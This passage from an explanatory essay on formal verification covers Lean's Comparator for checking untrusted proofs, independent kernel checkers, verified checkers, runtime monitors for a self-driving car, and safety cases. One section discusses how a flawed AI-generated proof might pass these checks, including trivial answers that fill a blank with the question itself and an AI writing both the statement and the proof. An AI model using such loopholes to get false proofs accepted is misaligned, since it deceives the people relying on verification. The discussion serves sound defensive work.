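The choice of output matters. The specification would correctly reject `[500; 42; 1]` because it isn't in order, but the author wouldn't learn that the specification fails to rule out lost elements. An author who forgot about lost elements when writing the specification may well forget them again when choosing the tests, so it helps if somebody else chooses the tests.

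IronSpec's sanity checker would also have raised a high-severity flag, because the specification never uses the input `l`. If the author then required only that the output be as long as the input, the specification would depend on `l` and this flag would disappear, but a function that turns `[42; 1; 500]` into `[0; 0; 0]` would still pass.

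## How can a verified system withstand an error that nobody finds?

Even a tool like IronSpec can miss errors in a specification, so engineers also try to limit the harm a remaining error can do. Some measures protect the proof, and others protect people when the proof no longer describes the world.

### A smaller amount to trust

An error can hide only in something that people trust without proof, so it helps to keep the trusted part small. The core of HOL Light, a small relative of Isabelle, has about 400 lines of OCaml, according to *FASiM* (2020). But the core also depends on OCaml itself, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two features of the language that undermined it. One bypassed the type system that protects theorems, and the other let a program edit a finished theorem so that it stated something nobody had proved.

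A small core is also slower. Lean's developers extended the kernel in Lean 4 to improve performance, adding fast arithmetic for large numbers and direct support for nested data types and record fields. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that these changes introduced some soundness bugs.

Users can apply the same principle to their own premises. Defining `pred` instead of stating an axiom about it requires one or two extra proofs. A one-page specification takes effort to write, but a colleague can read all of it. A short specification can still be incomplete, though, as the sorting specification was after it lost its second half.

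### Checking a stranger's proof with Comparator

Comparator is meant for a user who has a statement and receives a proof of it from someone they don't trust. The user writes the statement in one Lean file, with the proof left blank, and the other party supplies a second file with the same statement and a proof. According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works as follows:

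1. It builds the user's file in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result to a simple format.
2. It does the same with the submitted file.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the user's list, normally Lean's three standard ones.
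5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda as well.

Suppose the statement is that `sort` meets `correct_sort`. A cheat could redefine `sorted` so that every list counts as sorted, but the definitions would then differ at step 3. The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem would fail at step 4, because it needs a fourth axiom. An argument with a gap should fail at step 5.

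The documentation also lists what the user must still assume. The sandbox has to be secure, and at least one of the kernels used has to be correct. The user must not have built the submitted file beforehand, because building Lean code can run other programs, which could alter the trusted statement. The Lean Language Reference adds that Lean's logic has to be sound and that the trusted statement has to mean what the user thinks it means.

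Some tasks leave part of the statement open, which creates another loophole. A user might ask whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true by leaving a blank called `ChallengeSolution` and requiring a proof that the two are equivalent:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := Iff.rfl
```

The user wanted the blank filled with "true" or "false". This answer fills it with the question itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts the answer, so Lean's documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a person, of every such answer.

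Jason Rute raised a more basic objection in the discussion of Vergo's *TAIL* (2025), a template for AI-generated Lean proofs. Comparator assumes that the statement comes from an independent, trusted party, which Rute called "often unrealistic". If an AI wrote both files, step 3 compares the AI's statement with the AI's own copy of it. Vergo's template separates the statement and its definitions from the rest, so that a reviewer knows what to read. Rute liked this, but he thought he could get a false proof past the template's own checks and recommended Comparator for the checking.

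*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether, within a year, somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator and whose flaw takes experts on Lean's discussion forum at least 48 hours to find. The bet covers flaws in the statement as well as bugs in Lean.

Comparator requires an extra build and some computing time. Users also have to give up `native_decide`, since external checkers can't repeat a computation that relied on Lean's compiler. This is a serious drawback for proofs with long computations.

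### When two checkers are as good as one

Suppose that each of two checkers misses one bad proof in a thousand. If their faults are independent, the chance that both miss the same bad proof is

**1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000**

Suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses come from a shared mistake, perhaps because both programmers misread the same paper. One bad proof in 10,000 then passes both checkers because of that mistake. The independent faults add less than one in a million, so the total is about one in 9,900, roughly a hundred times worse than before. A third checker with the same mistake would hardly lower that chance. If one program is a copy of the other, the chance stays at one in a thousand.

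The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for Lean checkers, gives some idea of how faults overlap. In February, Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers there, three of them complete. By late November, the arena listed 36 entries in languages from Rust to COBOL, including several variants of the same program. Each must reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones.

The proof checker nanoclo wrongly accepts two of the suite's 97 invalid proofs, and lazylean accepts three, including the same two. If their faults were independent, they would have about 0.06 wrongly accepted proofs in common on average (97 × 2/97 × 3/97). The comparison is only an illustration, because the two shared proofs appear to be variations on one trick and the suite isn't a random sample of invalid proofs. But it shows that multiplying error rates can greatly underestimate how often real checkers make the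 same mistake.

The arena also keeps tests based on old mistakes so that new checkers don't repeat them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes a file that defines the natural numbers with a wrong rule for recursion, under which a function's value at n + 1 is always its value at 0. A checker should work out the right rule and compare it with the one in the file. If it instead compares the file's rule with itself, it will accept any rule. The AWS proof had a similar flaw, since it compared a built-in test with itself. Nanoda accepted the proof of `False` in `nat-rec-rules` until a later version fixed the fault.

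Both the official kernel and nanoda now reject all 97 invalid proofs in the suite, but the suite can't include a trick that nobody has thought of. The arithmetic also holds only if bad proofs turn up at random. Someone searching for a proof that both checkers wrongly accept needs to find only one, as in the Collatz case. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) therefore urges users who have to allow for malicious proofs to install the latest versions of both nanoda and Lean.

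Running a second checker takes little computation. On Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, the arena measured about 16 minutes of processor time for nanoda and 34 for the official kernel. Writing a second checker and keeping it up to date takes much more effort, and this work makes its faults different from the first one's.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Another possibility is to prove the checker correct. Carneiro's Lean4lean is a Lean checker written in Lean, so one can state and prove theorems about its code. Carneiro reported in 2024 that it could check all of Mathlib but ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

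The proof was far from finished. It needs a fact called unique typing, which means that any two types of the same expression are equal by Lean's rules. Carneiro had earlier published a conventional proof of unique typing, but it had an error in a technical lemma, so he now lists the fact as a conjecture. He still believes it, and his earlier result that Lean's logic is sound still holds because it can be proved another way. But that result applied to an older version of Lean, and Lean 4 changed the theory.

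Until somebody completes the proof, lean4lean is just a second checker that isn't very independent of the first. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean is derived directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. It rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but also seven valid ones, including a large one about the equations of fluid flow. These false alarms don't let anything false through, but somebody has to investigate them.

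Candle is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) present a theorem that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers the whole system down to the machine code, so a compiler bug of the kind that Csmith found in GCC can't invalidate a Candle proof unnoticed.

This theorem is conditional too. It covers only what Candle prints through a channel the kernel controls, so to get the guarantee, users must print a theorem with a particular command, according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*. The command also prints the logical context, which a person still has to read. Candle was verified in HOL4, another proof assistant, which could have bugs. Because of Gödel's theorem, nobody expects to prove higher-order logic sound within itself without adding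 an axiom, according to *Developments in Formal Proofs*.

The work was also slow. CakeML's list of earlier papers begins in 2013, and the first paper on Candle appeared in 2022. A project that uses Lean can't simply switch to Candle, because Lean proofs are written for a different logic.

### A car that can stop without its driver

Better checkers do nothing about a wrong model. For that, engineers can compare the model with the world while the system runs.

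The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a complicated, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A switch selects which one is in control. For example, an automated car might approach a parked lorry at 20 meters per second. A neural network drives, and the verified fallback only brakes. The switch chooses between them every half second. The engineers assume that the car can brake at 5 m/s² or more and accelerate at no more than 2 m/s².

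From 20 m/s, the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. But the switch can't wait until 40 meters remain, because the network stays in control until the next decision. At worst, it accelerates for the whole half second. The car then covers 10.25 meters and reaches 21 m/s, from which it needs another 44.1 meters to stop. The network may therefore continue only if at least 54.35 meters remain. In general, with distance d, speed v, braking b, acceleration A and decision interval T, the condition is:

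```
d >= v*T + A*T^2/2 + (v + A*T)^2 / (2*b)
```

If the condition holds at one decision, the car can still stop in time at the next, whatever the network does in between. The proof therefore doesn't have to cover the network, and the company can retrain it without redoing the proof. The method requires a second controller and loses some performance, because the fallback sometimes brakes when the network would have steered safely around the lorry. It also requires a safe fallback, which can't simply be stopping for an aircraft in flight.

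All of this assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². On ice it might brake at only 2 m/s². If the fallback then takes over at about 54 meters, the car hits the lorry at roughly 13.5 m/s.

ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, addresses this gap. It derives a formula for comparing successive measurements from a verified model, along with a proof that the formula is correct. For example, if the car was doing 20 m/s and has braked for half a second, the model allows a speed of at most 17.5 m/s. On the ice, the measured speed is 19 m/s, which the model rules out, so the monitor raises an alarm. As long as the measurements pass, the safety theorem also applies to the real car, barring sensor errors that the model leaves out.

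In this case the alarm comes too late, because the car is already braking and the fallback relies on the same false assumption as the switch. A monitor can restore safety only if it detects the failed assumption early or the fallback doesn't depend on it. The engineers could verify the fallback for braking of only 2 m/s², but the car would then have to react 120.5 meters from the lorry instead of 54.35, even on a dry road. Or they could use the monitor earlier, by having the car brake gently now and then in cold weather to measure its grip.

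Sensor errors delay the alarm further. In the water tank that loses 15% of its chlorine each hour instead of 20%, the concentration after one hour is 2.4 instead of the predicted 2.3. The sensor is accurate only to within 0.2, so this difference could be sensor error and doesn't yet justify an alarm. If the readings happen to be exact, the difference becomes too large to be sensor error by the fourth hour, well before the water passes the limit in the ninth. A stricter monitor would react sooner but would also stop the pump when nothing is wrong.

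### How narrowly did it pass?

A run either satisfies an ordinary specification or violates it, so a car that exceeds the required minimum distance by one centimeter passes just as one that exceeds it by ten meters does. A robustness score measures how far the run was from failing. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas developed such scores for temporal specifications, which describe how a system behaves over time.

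Take the requirement that the car always stays at least 2 meters from the lorry and slows to 1 m/s or less at some point within 8 seconds. In the model, the car behaves like this:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (meters) | 83.5 | 48.5 | 23.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Distance minus 2 | 81.5 | 46.5 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Speed (m/s) | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 minus speed | −19 | −14 | −9 | −4 | 1 |

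"Always" takes the smallest value in its row, 1.5, because one bad moment breaks the rule. "At some point" takes the largest value in its row, 1, because it needs only one good moment. "And" takes the smaller of these two results, so the whole run scores 1. ("Or" would take the larger.) A negative score would mean that the run violated the requirement.

If the real distance and speed always differ from the modelled ones by less than 1, the real car meets the requirement too. Engineers can therefore require a score above some margin instead of just above zero, similar to the margin that protects a neural network's answer from rounding. Testers can also look for violations of the requirement by repeatedly changing the inputs to lower the score.

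Somebody has to justify the size of the margin with measurements, and a larger margin means a slower car or a weaker dose of chlorine. The score of 1 also mixes meters with meters per second, so engineers have to decide how many meters count as much as one meter per second.

A high score can even be vacuous. Consider the rule "if the lorry is within 10 meters, the speed is at most 3". An "if" statement holds when its condition is false or its conclusion is true, so the rule's score is the larger of (distance − 10) and (3 − speed). A car that never comes within a kilometer of the lorry scores at least 990, but engineers learn nothing from that score about how the car behaves near the lorry.

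### Writing the assumptions down

Testing remains useful after a proof because it runs the whole program, including the parts that nobody proved. Fuzzing lean-zip led to the discovery of the overflow in Lean's runtime, which no theorem about compression would have revealed. *Who watches the watchers* notes that the same pattern occurs in the runtime's function for fetching random bytes.

Isolation limits the damage such a fault can do. If the decompressor runs in a sandbox, where it can't open other files or use the network, an attacker who takes control of it gains little. But programs must then pass data in and out of the sandbox, and the sandbox becomes one more thing to trust. Comparator's instructions, for example, include a command to work around a known weakness in its sandbox until Linux 7.1 fixes it.

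These measures are easiest to judge when somebody writes down what each of them is for. Industries such as nuclear power and railways use a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The seL4 developers' list of assumptions is a good start on one. A full safety case would also record why anyone should believe each assumption and what happens if it fails. For the car, part of it might read:

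| Assumption | Evidence | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | Track tests on dry and wet roads, none on ice | The monitor raises an alarm, and the car drives slowly near freezing |
| The switch decides every half second | Timing measurements under full load | A separate timer applies the brakes |
| The obstacle stands still | None, because it limits the claim | The proof doesn't apply, and the network has to cope |
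| The proof is valid | Comparator accepted it with two kernels | Nothing detects this until somebody rechecks the proof |

A table like this shows where the evidence is weak. After reading the third row, the company may decide to prove something about moving vehicles before it sells the car. The table also helps when the surroundings change, because an engineer who fits new brakes can look up which assumptions depend on them. This works only if somebody keeps the table current, which takes work for as long as the car is on the road.

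A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Hiring an independent reviewer to look for missing rows costs more, but the people who write a list are badly placed to notice the assumptions they never thought to question.
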